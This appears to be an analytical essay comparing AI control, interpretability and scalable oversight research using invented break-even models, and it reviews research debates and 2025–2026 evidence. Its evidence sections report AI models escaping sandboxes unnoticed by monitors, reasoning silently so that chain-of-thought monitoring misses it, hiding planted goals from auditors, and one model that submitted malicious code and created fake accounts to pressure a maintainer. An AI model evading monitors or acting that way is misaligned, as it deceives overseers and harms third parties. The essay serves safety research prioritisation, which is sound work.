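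Interpretability beats control when *r* is above 4*s*/3, and it beats oversight when *r* is above 1 − *s*. It comes first only if *r* is above both thresholds. As *s* rises, the first threshold rises and the second falls, so the higher of the two is at its lowest where they are equal, at *s* = 3/7 and *r* = 4/7. Interpretability therefore never comes first if *r* is below about 57%.

On a square map with *s* along the bottom and *r* up the side, oversight ranks first on the left, control ranks first on the right, and interpretability ranks first in a triangle at the top. Two of the triangle's corners are on the top edge, one at the far left and the other at *s* = 75%. All three approaches tie at the third corner, and a vertical line from there to the bottom edge separates oversight from control. If *s* is above 75%, control ranks first even for someone certain that internals are readable.

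| *s* | *r* | Control | Oversight | Interpretability | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.15 | Oversight |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.27 | Interpretability |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Interpretability |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Control |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 | Interpretability |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.285 | Control |

The map shows which disagreements affect the choice of top approach. If one person puts *r* at 10% and another puts it at 50%, their disagreement doesn't affect it, because interpretability loses either way. A set of priors covers an area of the map, and an approach dominates the other two if the whole area lies inside its region. For example, control dominates if *s* is between 0.5 and 0.7 and *r* is between 0.2 and 0.6. The least favourable corner for control is *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, where it removes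 0.20, compared with 0.18 for interpretability and 0.15 for oversight.

The regions depend on the invented coefficients as well as on the credences. If control prevents a fraction *k* of scheming failures instead of 0.4, it breaks even with oversight at *s* = 0.3/(*k* + 0.3), and interpretability can come first only if *r* is above *k*/(*k* + 0.3).

| Scheming failures that control prevents (*k*) | Control beats oversight when *s* is above | Interpretability can't come first when *r* is below |
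|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 73% |

Someone who knows only that *k* is between 0.2 and 0.6 can still rank oversight above control if *s* is below 33%, and control above oversight if *s* is above 60%. If *s* is between 33% and 60%, the ranking depends on how well control works.

The map also treats internals as equally readable in every kind of failure. This probably overstates how well interpretability works on scheming, because a scheming AI has a reason to hide what it is doing. Suppose *s* is 0.5, and *r* is 0.8 for other failures but only 0.3 for scheming. Interpretability then removes 0.165 and control removes 0.20. If *r* were 0.8 for both, interpretability would remove 0.24 and come first.

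### Slop or scheming

Researchers disagree widely about *s*. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that control addresses only a small part of the risk. Wentworth describes control research as exclusively about deliberate deception by early transformative AIs, which are powerful enough to change the world but not yet superintelligent. Wentworth expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence, and thinks disaster would most typically come about through "slop", AI research that looks right but is wrong.

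In the story, an AI company asks an early transformative AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces work that looks fine at first glance. The company can't test it by building a superintelligence, because that would mean taking the risk the research was supposed to remove. It therefore believes it has solved the problem and goes ahead. This can happen without anyone plotting, so catching AIs that plot doesn't help. In one variant, the AI is sycophantic and mostly finds clever arguments that the safety team's favourite ideas will work. The post also lists organisational failures, such as leaders who want only the appearance of safety.

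In the comments on the post, Wentworth explains why slop is likely. Training rewards whatever the evaluators like, and when answers are hard to check, evaluators have predictable biases. Bad answers that appeal to those biases can score higher than good ones. The same AI might therefore produce breakthroughs in fields where people can check its results, and slop in alignment. One commenter objected that an AI as good at alignment research as a human expert would know that its work was slop. Wentworth replied that knowing this wouldn't be enough, because training gives the AI no reason to try to avoid slop.

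Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that developed much of the work on control, replied that the post described control's main limitations reasonably well but was very unconvincing as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. Shlegeris felt that the burden of proof was partly on the sceptics, and wrote that stopping early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale "seems quite robustly good for reducing AI risk". Shlegeris didn't estimate how much risk this would remove, because that would require difficult forecasts, such as whether escaped AIs would push developers into building superintelligences they couldn't control.

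These two arguments are partly about different questions. An approach that is good under every reasonable prior dominates doing nothing, but it may not dominate the other approaches. At *s* = 0.1 on the invented map, control lowers the probability of failure by 0.04 and oversight lowers it by 0.27. Shlegeris could be right that control helps while Wentworth is right that something else helps much more.

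Some commenters also doubted that control is robustly good. One worried that it would prevent small disasters that might frighten people into taking alignment seriously. Shlegeris answered that the same argument would count equally against alignment research, and that control might catch AIs misbehaving. Another commenter argued that getting more useful work out of early AIs would speed up research on building superintelligence at least as much as research on aligning it. Shlegeris thought this objection applied to anything that gives developers more options, but accepted that it could be correct. If such side effects reduced control's value on the map by 0.05, its break-even point with oversight would rise from 43% to 50%.

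Shlegeris also defines control more broadly than Wentworth does, to include getting useful research out of scheming AIs and, as a special case, addressing some threats that don't involve scheming. If control prevents 40% of the scheming failures and 10% of the others, it beats oversight once *s* is above 33%. If it prevents 20% of the others, that threshold falls to 20%. So part of the dispute is about what control does, and a better estimate of *s* wouldn't settle it.

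They later argued about whether control would work against large numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. Shlegeris suggested asking such an AI the same question twice in different words and requiring a justification each time, because even von Neumann would struggle to invent consistent explanations that led to the same wrong answer. Wentworth strongly disagreed, because a good liar would choose a mistake that people naturally make, or a wrong answer that most experts believe, and would therefore give the same answer both times. Shlegeris didn't expect this problem to be very hard to mostly fix. Wentworth clarified that he was claiming only that fixing it would take more than asking twice.

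Shlegeris also pointed out that slop would be much harder to handle if the AIs producing it were scheming. Wentworth agreed that this was basically the crux, but thought it unlikely that AIs at that stage would scheme competently enough for scheming to be the main problem. About eight months after the original post, Wentworth added that they had identified their disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

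Other researchers have since moved some way towards Wentworth's view. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, finds it plausible that slop is the more typical path to disaster. Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris on control, expected at the beginning of 2025 that the main problem would be AIs that blatantly cheat on their tasks. By April 2026, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt thought that a world of slop was more likely around the time that AIs fully take over AI research, but also that companies would have a better chance of noticing and reducing the problem than Wentworth expects.

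Greenblatt still worries about scheming, and would worry much more if AIs began to reason in an internal form that people can't read. Even without that change, Greenblatt expects to be very worried about it at much higher levels of capability. If this is right, *s* is lower for the first AIs that automate research than for their successors, so a funder would need to specify which period the money is for before using the map.

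### Published credences about scheming

Several people have published estimates of the probability that AIs will scheme. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives 25%, assuming that developers use baseline machine learning methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. His main reason is that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, AIs with a very wide variety of goals would have a motive to do well.

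*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, published in late 2025, lowers a similar estimate from about 25% to about 15%. The estimate is for the first AIs able to make alignment research ten times faster, and it allows for the precautions developers are likely to take. The change came partly from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. R1 had plenty of knowledge about AI training and plenty of room to plan, but its reasoning in ordinary training showed no signs of scheming. The post attributes this to such models getting most of their knowledge from human text, which keeps their reasoning close to the mostly harmless ways people solve problems.

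*Conditional on scheming arising naturally, how capable will models be* (2025) gives a 56% chance that scheming ever emerges naturally, although multiplying out its table gives about 52%. In that table, the chance is about 29% if the developers are careful, 61% if only a small group inside the company cares about safety, and 89% if almost nobody does. The post says these inputs are based on "vibes", but the spread suggests much of the disagreement about scheming could be about how developers will behave.

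None of these numbers can go straight onto the map, because *s* is scheming's share of failures, not the probability that scheming occurs. Two people who agree about scheming can still rank the approaches differently if they disagree about other risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both give scheming a 15% chance and think a scheming AI would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time, so both put the risk of catastrophe from scheming at 6%. If the first person puts the risk from everything else at 4%, *s* is 60% and control beats oversight. If the second person puts it at 54%, *s* is 10% and oversight beats control by a wide margin.

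Estimates of the share itself are rarer. In an earlier online discussion of control, Greenblatt attributed about half of the existential risk from misalignment to scheming. In the comments on the 2026 post, Greenblatt suggested that perhaps a third of the risk comes from AIs that scheme before AIs make human researchers obsolete, and two thirds comes later. The two figures may be consistent, since some of the later risk could also come from scheming. On the invented map, control ranks above oversight at a half but below it at a third, so the choice of period could decide the ranking.

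### A model with two phases

The map assumes that things turn out well whenever control prevents a failure. But superintelligence could still cause a disaster after the world survives early schemers. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave a simple model with a 10% chance of disaster from early schemers and, if the world survives them, a 99% chance of disaster from superintelligence. In this model, spending $1 billion on control reduces the first risk to 5%, while spending it on alignment reduces the second to 98%.

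| Extra spending | Survive phase one | Survive phase two | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

Alignment adds 0.90 percentage points and control adds 0.05, so alignment does 18 times as much good for the same money. The commenter chose the two improvements by assuming that $1 billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving either phase, from 9:1 to about 18:1 in the first and from 1:99 to about 2:99 in the second.

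This assumption leads to a simple rule. If the chance of surviving a phase is *u*, doubling the odds changes it to 2*u*/(1 + *u*), which multiplies the chance of surviving both phases by

2 / (1 + u)

This factor grows as *u* shrinks, so the money does more good in the more dangerous phase. The ranking flips where the two risks are equal. With the commenter's risks, the factor is about 1.05 for control and 1.98 for alignment, so alignment comes first. If the risk in phase two were only 5%, control would come first. The same rule holds if the money triples the odds or raises them by a tenth, as long as it does the same for both phases.

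The share of failures that comes from scheming is a poor guide to which investment is better. If both risks are 50%, half of all worlds fail in phase one and a quarter fail in phase two. The two investments are then equally good, even though early schemers cause two thirds of the failures, and they do so only because phase one comes first.

The three-approach map needs a correction for the same reason. If a later failure would still occur in half of the cases where control prevents one, control's coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and its break-even point with oversight rises from 43% to 60%. If a later failure would occur in 99% of those cases, as in the commenter's model, control beats oversight only when scheming causes more than about 99% of failures. Someone who is pessimistic about superintelligence therefore has a reason to rank control lower, even if they are quite worried about early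 schemers.

Nobody knows whether $1 billion could double the odds of aligning a superintelligence, so it is easy to doubt the assumption that money works equally well in both phases. But with these risks, alignment money could do far less than that and still match control. It would only have to reduce the second risk from 99% to about 98.94%. Even if control eliminated the first risk completely, the chance of surviving both phases would only rise from 0.9% to 1%.

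Someone who wants to put control first therefore has to reject the 99% figure, argue that alignment funding achieves almost nothing, or claim that control also makes phase two safer. Shlegeris's point about sabotage supports the last claim, because AIs that secretly spoil alignment research in phase one make disaster in phase two more likely. To tie with alignment this way, control would have to halve the risk in phase one and also raise the chance of surviving phase two from 1% to about 1.9%. This seems like a large effect to expect, though less so to someone who thinks most early AIs will be schemers.

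### Why second place can still deserve much of the money

The commenter recommended spending billions on both control and alignment, and saw this as the opposite of Wentworth's conclusion. In the model, $1 billion spent on control raises the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points. If failure means that all eight billion people die, this saves four million lives on average, at $250 each. Alignment saves lives for about $14 each, but $250 is still extremely cheap. If every dollar spent on control is taken from alignment, however, Wentworth's ranking still holds in the model.

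A break-even credence shows where the next unit of effort should go, and this changes as an approach receives more effort. Suppose that on the invented map, each further unit spent on an approach prevents the same fraction of the remaining failures. If *s* is 0.3, the first unit of oversight reduces the probability of failure by 0.21, the second by 0.147 and the third by 0.103. The first unit of control reduces it by 0.12, so control should get a unit before oversight gets its third. Of the first six units, four should go to oversight and two to control, even though *s* is well below 43%, the credence above which control would get the first unit.

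The same calculation can be applied to the 20% that Shlegeris defended. With five units to spend, control deserves one of them if its first unit removes more than oversight's fifth:

0.4s > 0.3(1 − s) × 0.7⁴

This is true when *s* is above about 15%. Someone could agree with Wentworth that slop causes far more of the risk, put scheming's share at 20%, and still give control a fifth of the money. At 10%, control would get nothing until oversight had received six units. The exact figures come from invented coefficients, but an approach will usually deserve a substantial share at a much lower credence than it needs to deserve first place.

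The break-even credence also depends on what would happen without the extra money. Demski thinks that if slop is the main danger, the interests of alignment research and ordinary AI development converge. AI companies can't sell sloppy work for long, so they have their own reasons to fix the problem. If they would do half of the oversight work anyway, a funder's unit of oversight removes only 0.15(1 − *s*), and control ranks higher once *s* exceeds 27%. Greenblatt agrees that commercial incentives will help, but expects them to help least with confusing problems whose answers are very hard to check, such as how to align a superintelligence. A funder who supports oversight of that kind of work has less reason to halve its estimated effect.

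Some problems are also easier to work on than others. Greenblatt attributes only about a third of the risk to early schemers, but thinks the safety community should put roughly 1.5 times as much effort into them as into making it safe to hand research over to AIs. This is because progress on the handover is significantly harder to make, at least without also speeding up AI development in general. An AI company employee who commented on the post disagreed, arguing that the community already puts too much effort into scheming compared with scalable oversight, and that there are many more things to try on the handover than on scheming.

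## What current evidence says about AI control, interpretability and scalable oversight

The break-even map has five inputs: the share of failures that comes from scheming (*s*), the credence that people can read a model's internals (*r*), and the fraction of failures that each of the three approaches prevents. Nobody has measured any of these directly, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence about all five, and a few results could move a break-even point past the credences that people hold.

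### Scalable oversight as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI that tries to defeat it. They rate the players with Elo scores, which chess players also use. If the overseer's score in a game is O and the AI's is A, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

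Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it about 9%.

Each model has a general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. It also has two scores for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's game score stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general score, and levels off once extra ability stops helping. The slope of the line is the number of game points gained per point of general score.

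The ranking of two oversight methods can reverse as AIs get stronger if the overseer's lead shrinks faster under one method than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same overseer could use either method. Under method P, it leads by 300 points when the AI matches its general ability, and loses one point of that lead for each point the AI gains. Under method Q, it starts with a 100-point lead but loses 0.2 points for each point the AI gains.

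| Gap in general ability | Overseer wins with P | Overseer wins with Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 64% |
| 250 | 57% | 57% |
| 400 | 36% | 53% |
| 600 | 15% | 47% |

The methods break even at a gap of 250 points, which is the difference between the starting leads (200) divided by the difference between the slopes (0.8). Two people could agree on every number in the table and still prefer different methods if one is planning for next year's systems and the other for much stronger ones.

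Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent who eliminates one of them each night.
- In Debate, the overseer judges an argument between two AIs.
- In Backdoor Code, the AI hides a malicious flaw in a program and the overseer inspects it.
- In Wargames, the AI role-plays an attempt to escape from a fictional company while the overseer tries to prevent it, and a third model narrates what happens.

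In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with general ability, but their opponents hardly did. In Mafia both improved, but the overseers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more from extra ability than the overseers did. If both sides become more capable by the same amount, oversight should therefore get easier in the first three games and harder in Backdoor Code.

The main results are for nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose method P is used across a 400-point gap, and overseers also gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. A single step works 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer is 100 points ahead in each, so the chance that both work is 64% squared, or 41%. With three steps, the chance falls to 38%. Engels and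 colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps for each game, oversight across a 400-point gap succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

Debate's higher score doesn't show that it works four or five times as well as the other games, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the others. In a single debate, a judge who knew the answer 3.4% of the time and guessed otherwise would also score 51.7%.

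The games are also simple. Engels and colleagues prompted ordinary models to deceive instead of training them to, and extended the fitted lines without allowing for a point where more ability stops helping. In Wargames, the AI only had to describe an escape. The debaters hadn't trained against each other, so the results don't test the claims about training in the debate safety case. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were better hidden. That advantage should run out once a model almost always writes working code, so the 10.0% may be too pessimistic for later models.

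Taken at face value, the results lower the fraction of failures that oversight prevents when the gap is large. But Backdoor Code and Wargames resemble AI control at least as much as they resemble scalable oversight, so they lower control's fraction too. If both fractions fell by half, the break-even point between control and oversight would stay at 43%, because it depends only on the ratio of the two fractions. Interpretability could then come first on the map with *r* as low as 29%, down from 57%, provided the same gap didn't also make internals harder to read.

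The debate experiments from 2026 are more encouraging, but their results are hard to convert into an input for the map. The closest result is from Elasky and colleagues, who found that the share of wrong answers a judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the map requires a proportional reduction. A fall of eight points removes 40% of the errors if the starting rate is 20%, but only 13% if it is 60%. Using 40% or 13% for oversight would put its break-even point with control at 50% or 25%, respectively. The problems also had checkable answers, whereas people who worry about slop are mostly worried about work that doesn't.

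### Looking for hidden goals inside a model

Researchers can test interpretability by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and seeing whether an investigator finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then gave each model one of two kinds of further training to stop it from disclosing the behaviour.

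The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, usually had one additional tool, and finished by making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Models | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best behavioural tool | All | 35.5% | 58.0% |
| Five internal tools, on average | Learned from documents, weaker training against confessing | 40.2% | 46.9% |
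| Five internal tools, on average | Learned from conversations | about 34% | about 34% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | All | 35.5% | 22.3% |

In the best behavioural tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Internal tools helped with the easiest models, but tools that had worked elsewhere often made the agent perform worse on models trained more strongly against confessing.

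Part of the problem was the investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could turn up good evidence, the agent sometimes neglected the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small and now dated model, so a better one might get more out of the same tools.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, found a setting where the order reverses. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and its rule might be to break it when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and the rest were not trained to explain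 themselves. An investigator saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the other 90.

When the model's explanations were honest, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were missing or misleading, methods that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Other internal methods gave no reliable benefit, including sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into features people can interpret. According to Zhong and colleagues, most of these other methods mainly detected what was in the input, not which parts of it the model used.

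Many earlier tests of interpretability tools didn't check whether asking the model good questions would have revealed the same behaviour. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool that examines a model's internals can't improve the best possible prediction unless its output contains information that the model's answers and explanation don't. Interpretability should therefore get credit only for what it adds to careful questioning.

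The two benchmarks seem to disagree about models that conceal things. In Pando, examining the model's internals helped most when the model's explanation was useless, while in AuditBench it helped least when the model had the strongest training against confessing. But AuditBench's five internal tools didn't include the methods that worked in Pando. Two of the five, sparse autoencoders and a method that decodes a model's intermediate predictions, did little in either benchmark. The choice of method may matter more than whether an auditor examines a model's internals or asks it questions.

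Both benchmarks also use secrets that researchers planted in the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary significantly with how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. A scheming model might also learn to disguise its internal activity, which the models in these benchmarks had no incentive to do.

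Some doubts about relying on interpretability alone come from people who work on it. Arb Research lists a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and deprioritized research on them. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of DeepMind also wrote a paper on the difficulties of evaluating a deception detector. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real systems. They also had an automated system run 78 experiments to find better methods, but it found only modest gains.

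A rough calculation suggests that audits are still far from highly reliable. Suppose a developer has a 20% credence that its model has a hidden goal, and an audit would find such a goal 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit lowers the credence to about 9.5%. Lowering it to 1% would require an audit that finds about 96% of hidden goals. Real audits are probably less informative than this, because every AuditBench model had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often investigators would report one in a model that had none.

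Interpretability looks more useful as an addition to other methods than on its own. Two of AuditBench's internal tools beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours, though they trailed the best behavioural tools overall. This fits the supporting role that Shah and colleagues give interpretability.

On the map, this evidence lowers *r* for current methods. It also casts doubt on the assumption that interpretability prevents 30% of all failures when internals are readable. If the true figure were below about 17%, interpretability would never rank first, even for someone certain that internals are readable. Someone who expects much better methods in a few years could still assign a high *r*, but these experiments provide little support for that expectation.

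### Monitoring systems that can think without writing

AI control relies heavily on monitors, which are often AI models that read another model's actions and written reasoning. Several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before their release. UK AISI researchers had predicted this kind of weakening in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the changes had come "faster than we anticipated".

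AI models can now work out more without writing anything down, and a monitor that reads written reasoning can't catch a plan that doesn't appear there. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take the student about six minutes.

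Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to do this. By December, UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when told to, but still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being told to.

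In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more unwritten reasoning, and that some architecture changes added to this. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, could increase models' control over what appears in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning.

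The most direct evidence on control comes from a test in which UK AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer UK AISI didn't name, reached 32%.

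The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. The right figure for the map is 45%, because control's fraction measures how well control works against an AI that is trying to cause harm. The AI's willingness to try already affects *s*, so using 16% would count it twice.

The share of attempts that failed or set off an alarm therefore fell from at least 85% to 55%. If the fraction of scheming failures that control prevents fell in the same proportion, from 0.4 to about 0.26, control's break-even point with oversight would rise from 43% to about 54%. Someone who puts *s* at 50% would then switch from control to oversight. This calculation probably exaggerates the decline, because monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A real company could also use a stronger sandbox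 and let the monitor read the reasoning too.

Other evidence favours control more. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that current AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In one case Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. In a setting like that, faster responses might improve control more than better detection. Rein also warns that logs help only if the AI can't tamper with them.

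Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for written reasoning that is informative about their final output, without training them against a monitor. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models they had not degraded. It is still unknown whether the method would work on a leading model that hardly needs to write down its reasoning.

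### Recent misbehaviour and scheming's share of failures

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a UK AISI test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organisations.

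In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

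This is serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't fit the definition of scheming very well, because the model was pursuing its assigned task and the people it deceived weren't its developers. The incident is therefore weak evidence about *s*. It is more relevant to Shlegeris's broader definition of control, which covers some threats that don't involve scheming and so lowers control's break-even point with oversight.

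The incident also shows that monitoring can fail even when a model's reasoning is fully visible, because a monitor that reads "these people are simulated" may let the action through. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

How often such incidents turn up depends heavily on where people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts where this seemed possible and found three cases, or one in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found all four and nothing else as severe. UK AISI's rate was about one in five, with a different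 model and task and deliberate internet access. Anthropic's wider search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an AI that quietly sabotaged its work offline.

Some results suggest that newer models behave better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Newer Claude models also did better than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

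The value of *s* depends heavily on which explanation is right. In one set of pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Suppose a scheming model did so at the same rate, behaving well in those runs and misbehaving in the rest. It would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through ten runs without misbehaving, so a clean record of that length would hardly lower anyone's credence that it was scheming. If better training explains the improvement, the same record is a good reason to lower *s*.

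### When control becomes more necessary and less effective

A single finding can change two inputs in opposite directions. If a model can plan without writing anything down, it can scheme more easily, which is a reason to raise *s*. Its monitors are also less likely to catch it, which is a reason to lower *k*, the fraction of scheming failures that control prevents. Two people could therefore read the same UK AISI results correctly and disagree about whether to spend more or less on control.

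On the map, the amount of risk that control removes, divided by the amount that oversight removes, is

(k / 0.3) × s / (1 − s)

The second part is the odds that a failure comes from scheming. Control gains on oversight only if those odds grow by a larger factor than *k* shrinks. Suppose someone starts with *s* at 50% and *k* at 0.4, which puts control ahead, and the new evidence raises *s* to 60%. The odds go from 1 to 1.5:

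| *k* after the evidence | Control removes | Oversight removes | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 | Its lead grows |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 | Its lead shrinks |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 | It falls behind |

In the last row, scheming causes more of the failures than before and control is still the worse choice.

Looking inside a model also becomes more valuable as its written reasoning becomes less informative, since Zhong and colleagues found that internal methods helped only when explanations were missing or misleading. An improvement of 3 to 5 percentage points is too small to rank interpretability first, but a funder who already pays for monitoring might reasonably fund some interpretability to replace the information monitors are losing.

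### Inputs that are still guesses

The share of failures that comes from scheming is still mostly a guess. UK AISI's sandbox tests measured what models can do when told to escape, and the July incident involved a model overreaching on a task people had given it. Neither shows how often models develop goals of their own and hide them, let alone how often that would end in catastrophe.

The fraction of failures that each approach would prevent is also a guess. Experiments measure wins in a game, hidden behaviours found or escapes noticed, and there is no established way to convert these into catastrophes prevented. There is slightly more evidence for the credence in readable internals, but only for secrets that researchers planted. For oversight, people also have to guess how large the capability gap between the overseer and the AI will be when it matters most. A company can narrow that gap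 somewhat by using its strongest trusted model as the overseer.

None of these experiments tested control, interpretability and scalable oversight on the same AI systems with the same budget. The break-even points depend on how the approaches' effects compare, so a modest experiment comparing all three in this way could be more useful for ranking them than a very precise measurement of any one approach.

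## Varying many premises at once

Most of the calculations so far changed one input to the three-approach model and held the others fixed. This shows how far a single credence has to move to reverse a ranking. But people who disagree about AI usually disagree about several premises, and a ranking that survives each change separately can still reverse when two of them are made together.

### A reversal that needs two changes

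In the invented model, control removes 0.4*s* of the probability of failure, oversight 0.3(1 − *s*) and interpretability 0.3*r*, where *s* is scheming's share of failures and *r* is the credence that internals are readable. Suppose the compiler's best guesses are 0.25 for *s* and 0.45 for *r*, with reasonable ranges of 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.7. (These numbers are also invented, as are all the inputs to the model below.)

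| *s* | *r* | Control | Oversight | Interpretability | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.135 | Oversight |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.135 | Oversight |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.21 | Oversight |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Interpretability |

Oversight starts 0.09 ahead of interpretability. Raising *s* to its limit reduces that lead by 0.045, and raising *r* to its limit reduces it by 0.075. Neither change alone reverses the ranking, but together they reduce the lead by 0.12, which puts interpretability ahead by 0.03. Lowering either input widens oversight's lead, so someone who tested each input separately would report that nothing in the ranges changes the winner.

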